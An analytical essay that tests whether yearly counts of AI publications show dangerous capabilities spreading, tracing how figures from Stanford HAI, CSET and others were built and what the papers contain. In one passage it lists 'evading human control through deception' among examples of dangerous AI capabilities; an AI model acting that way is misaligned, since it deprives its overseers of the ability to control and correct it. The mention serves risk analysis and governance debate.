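# Does the number of AI papers published each year show that dangerous capabilities are spreading?

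## The argument from paper counts and the terms it uses

People often say that researchers publish about half a million papers on artificial intelligence (AI) each year, and AI now makes up roughly two fifths of all computer science publications. According to the volume argument, if so many people are publishing ways to build capable machines, more people must be gaining the ability to do harm with them, and governments ought to control the research more tightly.

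Judging the argument requires distinguishing between publishing a paper, releasing a program and releasing a trained model. It also requires separating how widely a technique is used from how dangerous it is, since a technique can reach thousands of new users without putting anyone in danger.

### How an AI result becomes public

An AI researcher with a new result often posts it first as a preprint, a paper that anyone can read online before other specialists have checked it. Some preprints are never checked. The best-known preprint site is arXiv. The author may then submit the paper to a journal or to a conference such as NeurIPS, where reviewers recommend whether to accept it. A conference paper counts as a formal publication in AI, whereas in many sciences conferences are mainly for giving talks.

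According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), journals carried the most AI publications in 2024, while conferences and preprint sites had about 62,000 each. The same work often appears in more than one of these, and some papers listed under preprint sites may have been accepted by a journal or conference that the database hasn't recorded yet.

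A company that releases a model may publish a technical report or a model card, which describes such things as the model's purpose, training data, test results and safety features. The company decides what either document includes, and no outside reviewer has to approve it.

All of these documents are descriptions, and knowing how a model is made helps show what they leave out. A developer writes a program (the code) and feeds it a large collection of text, images or other examples (the training data). The program then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until its outputs are good. These numbers, called the weights, hold what the model has learned. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) treat data, code and weights as separate components, and complain that developers often call a release "open" when they have shared only the weights.

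| What the developer publishes | What a recipient can do | What the recipient still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A paper | Understand the method and try to rebuild it | Working code, data, computing power, practical know-how |
| Training code | Repeat or change the training process | Data and computing power |
| Training data | Inspect what the model learned from, or train another model on it | Code and computing power |
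| Weights | Run the model and adapt it to new purposes | The means to reproduce it from scratch |

The difference between the top row and the bottom one is mostly money. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a reader who has only the paper may understand the method perfectly and still be unable to act on it. Someone who downloads the weights avoids that expense. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Open source normally also requires the training code and data. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with code for running them but not for training them, and their licence restricts how they can be used. Developers now rarely release training code. Stanford HAI found that they withheld it for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

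*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two cases that illustrate the difference in speed between copying a model and rebuilding one. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model, LLaMA, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020, and an outside group took until November 2022 to reproduce it and release an open equivalent, OpenFold. The two models differ in too many ways for this to count as a measurement, but one would expect copying a file to be faster, since rebuilding a system takes a team.

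Weights alone don't give someone everything they need either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Nobody can recall a paper or a set of weights once copies exist, but someone with the weights already has a working model.

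### Capability, diffusion and proliferation

A capability is something that an AI system, or a person using one, can do. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues also includes how competently the system does it and under what conditions. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish capability from performance, by which they mean a measurement such as a model's error rate on test data. A language model that gets better at predicting the next word may gain the ability to solve programming problems, or nothing that a user would notice. So a paper can report a real improvement in performance without adding any capability.

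A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm through misuse or lack of control. Anderljung and colleagues give examples that include enabling a non-expert to make a new biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. They concede that it is unclear where to draw the line. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a longer list that includes the ability to do AI research and development. This blurs the line further because that ability overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

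Diffusion is the spread of a capability, beneficial or harmful, from those who first had it to others. Publication alone doesn't cause it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a sequence from technology to access, adoption, diffusion and finally economic results. Adoption is the slow step because organisations have to find skilled people and usable data and change how they work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on how fast AI will change society, similarly argues that the impact comes when improvements are turned into applications that spread through the economy, and that the speed of each stage is limited.

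Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to people or states that might use it to do harm, but writers use the word loosely. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it means that powerful AI with both peaceful and harmful uses becomes accessible to a wide range of actors, including terrorists and rogue states. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, uses it for a whole pattern of smaller, cheaper, decentralized and openly released models, and sees promise in some of them. Anderljung and colleagues count OpenFold as a case of proliferation, though they note that some of their cases may be benign.

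Diffusion and proliferation need separate words because not all diffusion is proliferation. Suppose doctors at a hospital read a paper about an image classifier, a program that tells healthy eyes from diseased ones in photographs of the retina, and the hospital installs it. This is diffusion, because people now have a capability they lacked. It isn't proliferation, because although a wrong answer could hurt a patient, the classifier can't be made into a weapon and the hospital doesn't want to harm anyone. It would be proliferation if a criminal gang got a model that could break into the hospital's computers.

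Something close to the hospital example has happened in India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied a system there that detects eye disease caused by diabetes, which clinicians have used on more than 600,000 patients, in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. In a random sample of 4,537 patients, the system caught 97.0% of the severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the people without severe disease. The United Nations panel credits the combination of this screening and an existing care network, which made sure patients got follow-up treatment, with saving thousands of people from preventable blindness. The algorithm would probably have achieved much less without that network.

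A paper on the eye classifier adds as much to a count of AI papers as a paper on breaking into hospitals does.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the volume argument has five premises:

1. About half a million AI papers appear each year.
2. That count measures useful new knowledge.
3. Published knowledge is a main route by which capability spreads.
4. That spread adds more danger than protection.
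5. Restricting publication would reduce the danger at an acceptable cost.

No author appears to have stated all five premises together. The argument combines separate claims, and the people who come closest to stating one of the premises often mean something else.

No one seems to defend premise 2 openly. Stanford HAI counts AI publications every year as a signal of research activity, but it warns that "publication volume is not a measure of research quality".

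Premise 3 has partial support. Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that many of the most capable models relied on simple techniques and freely available data, and that other groups commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years of their announcement. Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and security, goes further and blames the field's open-source culture for "an irreversible proliferation of increasingly weaponizable AI systems". But its evidence concerns models and software, which developers can release without writing a paper. There is also reason to doubt the premise because, according to Pilz and colleagues, leading developers had become reluctant to publish their advances, which then spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees changing companies.

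*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* comes closest to premise 4. It argues that the spread of an AI system is dangerous even if the system has no direct harmful use, because it could help more groups develop frontier AI and so make a coordinated pause harder. This claim is also about systems. Tse and colleagues, by contrast, list the diffusion of power among the benefits of openness. Anyone who proposes to restrict AI research by treaty must believe something like premise 5.

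The premises are independent, in the sense that any one of them can fail while the other four stand:

- The true number of papers might be half the usual figure. A quarter of a million useful papers could still spread dangerous capabilities, and restricting them could still be wise.
- The figure might be right although most papers repeat earlier work. The few thousand that matter could then do all the spreading.
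- Capability might travel mostly through downloaded weights, theft and people changing jobs. Publication would be a minor route, yet holding back a handful of papers could still reduce the danger cheaply.
- Defenders might gain more from the literature as a whole than attackers do, and it could still be worth withholding the worst of it.
- Premises 1 to 4 might all be true and restriction might still be a mistake, because other groups would find the same methods anyway or because medicine and other fields would lose too much.

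The argument is less secure than it looks because it needs all five premises to be true. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The premises are probably correlated to some degree, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly doubts add up.

The argument depends most on premise 5. Anyone already convinced of it has a reason to restrict publication without counting papers. The other four premises extend that reason from a few alarming papers to AI research as a whole, and only premises 1 and 2 make the number of papers evidence of anything. Without those two, there might still be a case for restriction, but it would rest on what particular papers contain.

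### The weakest and the strongest version

In its weakest form, the argument concludes from the total alone, half a million papers a year, that dangerous capabilities are spreading. The hospital example shows why this doesn't follow. If the number of papers on eye screening doubled, the total would rise, but nobody would become more able to do harm. The total could also fall while the danger grew, for instance if researchers stopped publishing and shared a harmful technique privately. Papers also differ greatly in how much they matter. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* singles out methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of an AI system as possibly too sensitive to share. One paper on such methods could matter more than ten thousand others.

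A much better version of the argument treats papers as evidence of who can do AI research. Writing a paper requires learning the field's tools, so more papers from more places would mean that more people in more countries have that ability, whatever the papers contain.

There is decent evidence that AI skills are spreading. Stanford HAI describes AI research as becoming more geographically distributed. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the United States' share of AI projects with at least a small following fell from nearly 80% in 2011 to 31.7% in 2025. The spread of skills could plausibly help spread capabilities too. Pilz and colleagues describe an "access effect", in which the cost of training a model to a given standard falls over time, so groups with less money can reach a level that only rich ones could reach before. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard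 test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They add that computing power alone doesn't guarantee a powerful model, because large training runs also take talented researchers. If that's right, cheaper training and a growing supply of trained people each lower a barrier to building powerful models.

Being able to do AI research is far short of being able to build the most capable systems. The United Nations panel notes that only a handful of actors have trained frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. According to Stanford HAI, academia produced 68% of the 2024 AI publications whose authors had a known affiliation, but only one of the notable models of 2025, compared with 87 from industry. The geographic record is also incomplete, with no known country for 39% of the 2024 publications.

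The strongest version also fits badly with premise 5. If the worry is that many more people now have the skills, restricting what they publish would not remove those skills. It might slow down the next generation of students, but that includes those who would have gone on to build eye classifiers.

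## How many AI papers are published each year

The figure of half a million comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), which put the world's AI publications in 2021 at 496,010. No later edition has repeated it. The next edition gave about 242,000 for 2022, and the 2026 edition gives about 258,000 for 2024. The 2022 figure is about half the 2021 figure because the sources and counting method changed, not because research output halved.

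### Where half a million came from

Stanford HAI got its earlier figures from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET had merged six collections of scholarly records, including arXiv, the commercial databases Dimensions and Web of Science, and the large Chinese database China National Knowledge Infrastructure. It then used classifier software to decide which English-language records counted as AI papers. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* used this method and gave 334,497 publications for 2021, about double the 162,444 for 2010, and Popular Science reported the doubling.

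A year later the total for 2021 had risen to 496,010. CSET had added Chinese-language papers, found by searching for Chinese AI keywords. The databases had also had another year to add records from 2021, and the 2022 edition had warned that its figure might be too low because of such delays. Stanford HAI doesn't divide the increase of about 161,500 between the two causes, but a rough estimate is possible from the types of document. Theses rose from 1,140 to 29,880 and journal articles from 172,110 to 293,480, while conference papers rose by only 18% and preprints by 15%. If late records added 15% to 18% to the whole English-language count, they would explain 50,000 to 60,000 of the increase, leaving about 100,000 for the Chinese search. The estimate is rough because some of the extra conference papers were probably Chinese too.

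Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gave 242,290 publications for 2022, an increase of 1.1% on the year before, which implies about 240,000 for 2021. That is 52% lower than the previous edition's figure for that year. A footnote explains that CSET had changed both its data sources and its method, but it understates the effect by saying that the numbers "differ slightly" from the earlier ones.

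Language can't fully explain the difference, because the 2024 edition still covered Chinese as well as English. Preprints and theses seem a more likely cause. The 2023 edition counted 65,210 preprints and almost 30,000 theses for 2021, whereas the 2024 edition counted 5,070 preprints and 700 dissertations for 2022. Either CSET's new sources lacked most of these documents or they classified them as another type. The trend in conference papers also differs, with the 2023 edition showing a peak in 2019 and a fall of a fifth by 2021, while the 2024 edition shows a 39% rise between 2020 and 2021.

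Stanford HAI changed its method again for the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). It now classified the papers itself, using OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers, and counted only English-language papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science. It found 242,740 publications for 2023, almost exactly the previous edition's figure for 2022. The match is a coincidence, because the 2025 edition reports growth of 19.7% over the year, which puts the 2022 total at only about 203,000 by the new method. The 2026 edition used the same method and reported 257,890 publications for 2024, up 6.3%.

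The claim that AI makes up two fifths of computer science is based on this smaller count. If 257,890 publications are 40.9% of the total, OpenAlex has about 630,000 computer science publications for 2024. For half a million AI papers to make up the same share, there would have to be over 1.2 million. People often quote the half-million figure alongside the two-fifths share, but the two come from incompatible counts.

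### How a count is made

Nobody has a complete list of the world's papers, so every count starts with a database. *Documentation*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that publishes data on research, describes how CSET's current collection works. The collection holds records of more than 280 million articles from OpenAlex, arXiv, Semantic Scholar, Papers with Code and The Lens. None of these sources includes unpublished military or commercial research. Changing one source can visibly affect the count. When CSET stopped using Web of Science in 2025, it lost about 7% of its publications, according to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, though ETO found the loss fairly even across regions and fields.

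Whoever is counting must also decide which fields to search. Suppose a radiologist trains a neural network to find tumours in scans and publishes the result in a medical journal. If OpenAlex doesn't label the paper as computer science, Stanford HAI's classifier doesn't process it, and Stanford HAI acknowledges that its count may be too low as a result. ETO searches every discipline. Its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 English-language articles on AI in medicine alone between 2019 and 2024. Many of those may also have a computer science label, so adding them to Stanford HAI's total could count papers twice.

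ETO's classifier works only on English text, but it needs just a title or an abstract, so a Chinese article with an English abstract can still be counted. ETO has lost access to many of the China-based journals it used to cover, so CSET could not easily reproduce its 2023 total today.

The count also depends on which document types it includes. Of the 496,010 publications for 2021, 59% were journal articles, 17% were conference papers, 13% were preprints and 6% were theses. The rest were books, book chapters and unidentified documents. Counting only journal articles and conference papers would have given about 379,000.

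A classifier then has to pick out the AI papers, and there is no agreed definition of one. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, compared four ways of doing it on the same 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards:

| Method | How it picks out AI papers | Papers found | Share of leading AI conference papers it recognises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword search | Looks for 104 English and 35 Chinese terms in titles and abstracts | 2.49 million | 50% |
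| Fields of study | Compares the text with descriptions of each research field | 2.72 million | 44% |
| Classifier trained on arXiv | Learns from the subject tags on arXiv papers | 2.71 million | 81% |
| Citation clusters | Groups papers by citation links and accepts a group if most of it looks like AI | 1.73 million | 76% |

The choice of method alone can change the total by more than half. The methods also differ in which papers they select, much more than their totals suggest. The field method and the arXiv classifier found almost the same number, but only 56% of the papers on either list were also on the other. Together, the four methods selected 5 million different papers, but only 595,000 of them were on all four lists.

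The conference test shows why no classifier can settle which papers count as AI. The arXiv classifier rejected a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, that had appeared at a conference on the World Wide Web. Few people would call that AI research, so the classifier was arguably right and the test wrong. The classifier also rejected a paper on correcting for selection bias in statistics, which had appeared at a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and is more plausibly AI research.

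CSET chose the arXiv classifier for English. On arXiv papers set aside for testing, about 89% of the papers it selected had an AI tag (its precision), and it found 87% of the papers that had one (its recall). At those rates, if there were 1,000 AI papers, it would find 870 and wrongly add about 108 others. The total of 978 would be close to the true count because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

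The classifier's errors may not cancel outside arXiv, because its precision depends on how common AI papers are in the collection. If, for illustration, a fifth of arXiv papers were about AI, the test results would mean that the classifier wrongly selects about 27 of every 1,000 non-AI papers. If it made mistakes at the same rate in a collection where only 3% of papers were about AI, roughly half of its selections would be wrong. The real error is probably smaller, since a chemistry paper is harder to mistake for AI than a paper from a neighbouring branch of computer science. But Schoeberl and colleagues could not measure it, because nobody has labelled the wider literature by hand.

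### Duplicates and missing years

The same research can have separate records as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article. ETO treats two records as the same article if they match on two of the following: title, abstract, reference list and DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper). One match is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. ETO also merges records from the same year whose titles and abstracts are almost identical, and it dates the article by its earliest version. It could still count a paper twice if the authors changed the title, rewrote the abstract and updated the references before journal publication.

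Adding up categories also counts some publications more than once. In the 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index, the document types add up to about 295,000 although the total is 242,290, because a single publication can belong to several types. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) adds up CSET's figures for each country to get a world total, so a paper by an American and a Chinese author counts twice. There were about 10,500 such papers in 2021, according to the 2023 edition of the AI Index. Papers with no known country are presumably left out of the sum, which lowers the total.

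Counts for recent years are always incomplete because databases take time to collect records. ETO's rule of thumb is that the latest two years may be missing a material share of their articles. The OECD's AI observatory, OECD.AI, also uses the OpenAlex catalogue, and its methodological note, *OpenAlex*, describes a drop in the 2024 data that came partly from changes in how the catalogue processes records. In Stanford HAI's data, the share of publications with no known country almost doubled in 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the available data. The slow growth it reports for 2024 may therefore be partly due to changes in the catalogue.

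### An estimate from CSET's Research Almanac

The best evidence for a larger current total comes from ETO's Research Almanac, an online dashboard that covers English-language articles in every field. Its table of countries lists 459,932 AI articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation, or 25% of all AI articles. Dividing 459,932 by 0.25 gives a world total of about 1.84 million articles over six years, or 307,000 a year.

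Rounding makes little difference to the total. A share that rounds to 25% lies between 24.5% and 25.5%, which puts the total between 1.80 and 1.88 million articles. The figures for the United States (261,681 articles, a 14% share) and the other large countries fit the same range. As a further check, ETO's figures for medicine show nearly 200,000 articles, roughly 10% of the total.

ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac says that articles without a known country still count towards overall output. If ETO left them out when calculating the shares, the real total would be higher, but probably not by much, since the medicine figures point to a total not far above 1.84 million.

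An average of 307,000 a year hides a lot of growth, so 2024 must have been well above it. Suppose that output doubled between 2019 and 2024 and grew by the same percentage each year. The annual growth factor would be the fifth root of 2, or about 1.149. If *a* is the number of articles in 2019, then:

*a* × (1 + 1.149 + 1.149² + 1.149³ + 1.149⁴ + 1.149⁵) ≈ 8.72*a* = 1.84 million

This gives about 211,000 articles in 2019 and 422,000 in 2024.

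It seems reasonable to assume that output doubled. ETO reports that output grew by 119% in China, 35% in the United States and 212% in India over the period. Applying the same method to each of the ten largest countries and adding up the results gives combined growth of about 83%, which would put the world total for 2024 at about 406,000. Countries outside the top ten may have grown faster or slower. World output would have needed to triple in five years to reach half a million in 2024, and although the number of papers on AI in medicine did triple, the total for the whole field almost certainly didn't.

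An estimate of about 420,000 for 2024 is therefore unlikely to be far off in either direction, at least for the articles that ETO has collected so far. It is over 60% higher than Stanford HAI's 257,890 for the same year, although both counts are limited to English. Stanford HAI counts only computer science papers, which probably explains much of the gap, and the different databases and classifiers explain the rest.

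### Broader and narrower counts

Other figures measure something larger or smaller than AI research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, use Dimensions to show how fast research is growing, and their table lists 818,642 publications for 2024 under information and computer science. They treat growth in this category as growth in AI, but the category covers all of computer science. Its total is useful as an upper limit. Half a million AI papers would be 61% of the category, which is implausible unless many of those papers belong to other fields.

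At the other extreme, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counts 12,026 papers at five leading conferences in 2024: AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS. That is less than 5% of Stanford HAI's total and less than 3% of the Almanac's estimate. The count leaves out the main conferences on computer vision and natural language processing, so it doesn't cover all of the field's most selective research.

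Some people count only papers on arXiv. Open Data Pages' *Number of AI-related research papers published, from 2000-2024* does this, starting with 154 papers in 2000, on the grounds that most computer science papers are available there. In Stanford HAI's count for 2024, only about a quarter of AI publications came from arXiv and similar sites. The actual number on arXiv could be higher, because a database may list a paper under the journal or conference that later accepted it.

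OECD.AI defines an AI paper more strictly than Stanford HAI does in one respect. It counts a paper in the OpenAlex catalogue only if OpenAlex has tagged it with artificial intelligence or machine learning. A paper tagged only with computer vision or speech recognition doesn't qualify. The OECD calls the results conservative, and its methodological note gives no annual total.

The table below compares the main counts. The growth rates are averages over the years shown, and the Almanac's rates depend on the assumptions above.

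| Source | Year | Publications | What it counts | Average growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford HAI, 2022 edition | 2021 | 334,497 | English, all fields | 6.8% (2010–2021) |
| Stanford HAI, 2023 edition | 2021 | 496,010 | English and Chinese, all fields | 8.6% (2010–2021) |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 edition | 2022 | 242,290 | English and Chinese, CSET's revised sources and method | 8.8% (2010–2022) |
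| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | 2023 | 242,740 | English, computer science only | 9.1% (2013–2023) |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | 2024 | 257,890 | English, computer science only | 8.8% (2013–2024) |
| Stanford HAI, arXiv and similar sites | 2024 | 62,520 | The preprint part of the row above | Not given |
| ETO, Research Almanac | 2024 | About 420,000 (estimate) | English title or abstract, all fields | About 13–15% (2019–2024) |
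| OECD.AI, *OpenAlex* | – | No total given | Papers tagged AI or machine learning | Not given |
| Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, from Dimensions | 2024 | 818,642 | All information and computer science | 11.5% (2019–2024) |
| Coakley and colleagues | 2024 | 12,026 | Five leading AI conferences | 26% (2014–2024) |

### How fast the number is growing

Stanford HAI's editions differ by a factor of two on the size of the literature, but all five put its average long-run growth between 7% and 9% a year. At that rate, the number of publications doubles every eight to ten years. Growth is easier to measure than size because a classifier that misses the same share of papers every year still measures the growth rate correctly.

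Growth figures for a single year are much less reliable. The last three editions reported growth of 1.1%, 19.7% and 6.3%, and it's hard to believe that research itself changed pace so much.

The growth rate has also varied around the average. An OECD study by Baruffaldi and colleagues, summarised by the technology policy think tank ITIF (2020), used machine learning to identify AI papers and found that their number grew by 10% a year from 2005 to 2015 and 23% a year from 2015 to 2018. The Almanac's estimate suggests a rate between those two for 2019 to 2024. Dimensions data show that the rest of science grew more slowly over those years, with total increases of 12% in physics and 26% in biomedical research, compared with 72% in information and computer science.

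The five conferences grew much faster than any of the broad counts, from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. The 2014 figure is a little low because IJCAI didn't meet that year, but that is far too small a gap to explain a tenfold rise. Anyone who judges AI research by its best-known conferences will think its output doubles every three years.

Some of the growth comes from researchers who were already publishing. Stanford HAI notes that people in software engineering, hardware and human-computer interaction now contribute to AI. When a software engineer who writes two papers a year starts using language models, the yearly number of AI papers goes up by two without changing the total number of papers. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 21.6% in 2013 to 41.8% in 2023, then fell slightly in 2024, so researchers moving into AI may account for a good part of the increase.

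None of these series has a complete total for 2025 or 2026. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses OECD.AI data through 2025, but these data are each country's share of the total, and Hung describes the 2025 figures as provisional.

### When half a million is right

The figure was correct for 2021 if "AI publication" means any work in English or Chinese, in any field, that CSET's old method identified, including theses and preprints. Nobody has continued that count.

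Half a million was too high for the number of English-language AI articles across all fields in 2024, but it is probably about right now. If the total kept growing by 13% to 15% a year from a little over 400,000 in 2024, it would have been between 450,000 and 490,000 in 2025 and would pass half a million in 2026. A surge of machine-written papers could have meant it reached that number sooner.

Adding Chinese-language work would have taken the total past half a million sooner. The Chinese search seems to have added about 100,000 publications for 2021. If that number merely held steady, and few of those publications were already in ETO's count because they had English abstracts, the combined total for 2024 would have been around 520,000. This figure relies on two estimates and a classifier whose accuracy outside arXiv is unknown, so it could easily be off by 100,000.

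Computer science produces about 250,000 English-language AI papers a year, half the number in Premise 1. At its average growth rate since 2013, Stanford HAI's current series wouldn't reach half a million until 2032. Premise 1 is therefore roughly true of AI research in the broadest sense, which includes many papers by doctors, engineers and others who apply AI to their own subjects, but false of the narrower field that develops AI.

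## What the papers contain and what leading companies leave out

Premise 2 is that the number of AI papers measures useful new knowledge. That is true only if the average paper remains about as useful when the number of papers grows, and if the most important work is published. There is reason to doubt both conditions, but the second is the more serious problem because the companies that build the most capable models publish little about how they do it.

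### Subjects

Much AI research applies AI to other fields. Medicine alone accounts for about a tenth of the English-language AI articles in ETO's data. These papers can be very useful, but a hospital team that trains a standard image classifier on its own scans usually learns something about medicine and little about how to build better AI.

ETO also counted more than 130,000 articles on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, from 2019 to 2024. They made up about 7% of all AI articles in that period, but their annual number grew by 886%. If they grew by the same percentage every year, there were about 51,000 in 2024, or 12% of that year's estimated 420,000 AI articles. The real figure is probably higher, because interest rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

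Generative AI (systems that produce text, images and so on) has a similar share in Stanford HAI's narrower count of computer science papers, at about 34,200 of the 257,890 publications in 2024, or 13%. Stanford HAI puts machine learning at 37% of AI research and computer vision at 22.4%, but these are shares of all the topic labels, and one paper can have several. Of the papers themselves, 76% have the machine learning label and 46% have the computer vision label.

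Little AI research is about safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of AI research, using a very broad definition that includes security and related concerns. ETO's newer country figures imply about 56,000 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or 3% of AI articles, since the 11,829 with American authors made up 21% of the world total. Safety articles are cited more often, though, averaging 28 citations in the earlier data, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

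Even a breakdown by subject is a poor measure of danger, because a paper on a much cheaper way to train a powerful language model gets the same label as one on how well a chatbot marks essays.

### Authors

Universities write most AI papers, about 68% of the 2024 publications with a known affiliation. Stanford HAI attributes another 12.4% to government institutions, 11.5% to industry and 4.6% to nonprofits. Industry's share is higher in the United States, at about a quarter, and in China, at 18%.

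Microsoft published 4,641 AI articles from 2019 to 2024, more than any other company in ETO's data, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences published 25,877. Together, the ten companies that published the most wrote at most about 1.5% of all AI articles.

The growth figures by country are the best evidence in these counts that the ability to do AI research is spreading. The last column of the table, calculated from ETO's figures, shows the share of each country's articles that were among the 10% most cited in the world.

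| Country | AI articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Share in the world's most-cited 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 459,932 | 119% | 22.3 | 13% |
| United States | 261,681 | 35% | 33.9 | 16% |
| India | 186,797 | 212% | 11.4 | 6% |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 48% | 34.2 | 18% |
| Germany | 66,723 | 43% | 27.1 | 13% |
| Japan | 57,389 | 14% | 13.9 | Under 10% |
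| South Korea | 47,772 | 87% | 24.6 | 14% |

India's citation average is low partly because its output is growing fast, so more of its papers are recent and have had less time to attract citations. The last column largely avoids this problem because ETO identifies the most-cited articles separately for each year of publication. Only 6% of India's articles are in the top tenth, but that is still 11,448 articles, which puts India fourth in the world, not far behind the United Kingdom. Saudi Arabia, which isn't among the ten largest publishers, had more articles in the top tenth than Japan or France.

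The number of publications with American authors in Stanford HAI's lists of the 100 most-cited AI publications also fell, from 64 for 2021 to 46 for 2024, while China's number rose from 33 to 41.

Some of China's growth may come from researchers switching from Chinese journals to English ones, which adds articles to ETO's data even if they do no more research. This can't explain much of India's growth, since Indian scientists already published mostly in English. It seems safe to conclude that many more people in many more places can now do competent AI research, though this doesn't show how much they have discovered. The better version of the volume argument depends only on their being able to do the research.

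### Why a count can grow faster than knowledge

Researchers need publications to get jobs, promotions and grants, so they have a reason to split one result between two papers or write up one that adds very little. They have much less reason to publish a failure. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams note that AI researchers seldom report negative results, which earn few citations and which reviewers often reject. The literature therefore includes many small successes but omits some useful knowledge, such as which promising methods don't work. *More papers, fewer breakthroughs*, a commentary on the use of AI in science, warns that scientists who can publish with little effort may lose the motivation to take on risky, long-term research.

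Much of the AI software that people publish also gets little use. Stanford HAI counted about 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub in 2025, and fewer than 4% had at least ten stars, which work like public bookmarks.

A field may also publish so many papers that its researchers get worse at noticing good ideas. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already well known. The list of most-cited papers changed less over time, and a new paper was less likely ever to join it. Chu and Evans suggest that people with too much to read rely on work that everyone else knows, so new ideas compete with each other for attention and few get enough to catch on.

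Citations measure attention, however, and researchers can learn a great deal without changing which papers they cite most. They often cite a famous method as a formality while making steady progress on a specialised problem. There is also a technical objection to the disruption index, which Chu and Evans use for part of their evidence. The index gives a paper a higher score if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation*, point out that reference lists have got longer and that a longer list is more likely to include the older work, so the index would fall even if new papers were as original as before. Their objection doesn't affect the finding about the list of most-cited papers, which doesn't use the index.

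Reference lists in AI papers have got longer. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) found in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* that the average NeurIPS paper had about 11 references in 1987 and 61 in 2022.

AI doesn't fit Chu and Evans's theory neatly, because its leading ideas have kept changing even though the field is large. The field was already large in 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and much of the field adopted it within a few years. What people use has changed just as fast. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, tools for classifying text, representing it as numbers or processing audio made up nearly 70% of downloads of the most popular models in 2022 and less than 6% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Chu and Evans still give a good reason to expect that a big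 field will overlook some important papers.

Survey papers summarise what others have found and, by design, contain no new results, though a good one saves its readers months of work. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) searched arXiv's computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 for titles with words such as "survey" or "overview". They found 10,063, with faster growth from around 2022. They also saw more than five reviews of a single new standard for connecting language models to other software appear in about a month. When they compared ten recent surveys on one topic, each pair shared an average of 60–70% of their references.

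The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because two careful surveys of one topic should cite many of the same papers. Surveys also can't have inflated the total much, because even if all 10,063 were about AI, they would be less than 1% of the AI articles that ETO's figures imply for those years.

### Machine-written papers

Language models could raise the count far more than surveys do, because they make every kind of paper quicker to write. *Scientific production in the era of large language models (2025)* compared researchers' output before and after they started using language models with that of similar researchers who didn't use them. Adoption was associated with a large increase in output on all three preprint sites studied. The models may not have caused the whole increase, since researchers with a backlog of results to write up have more reason than most to start using them.

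The extra papers can add to public knowledge. A scientist who struggles to write in English, for example, may now be able to publish work that went unpublished for years. But if each researcher now writes more papers, the count becomes a worse guide to the number of researchers. Growth since about 2023 is therefore weaker evidence that skills are spreading than earlier growth is.

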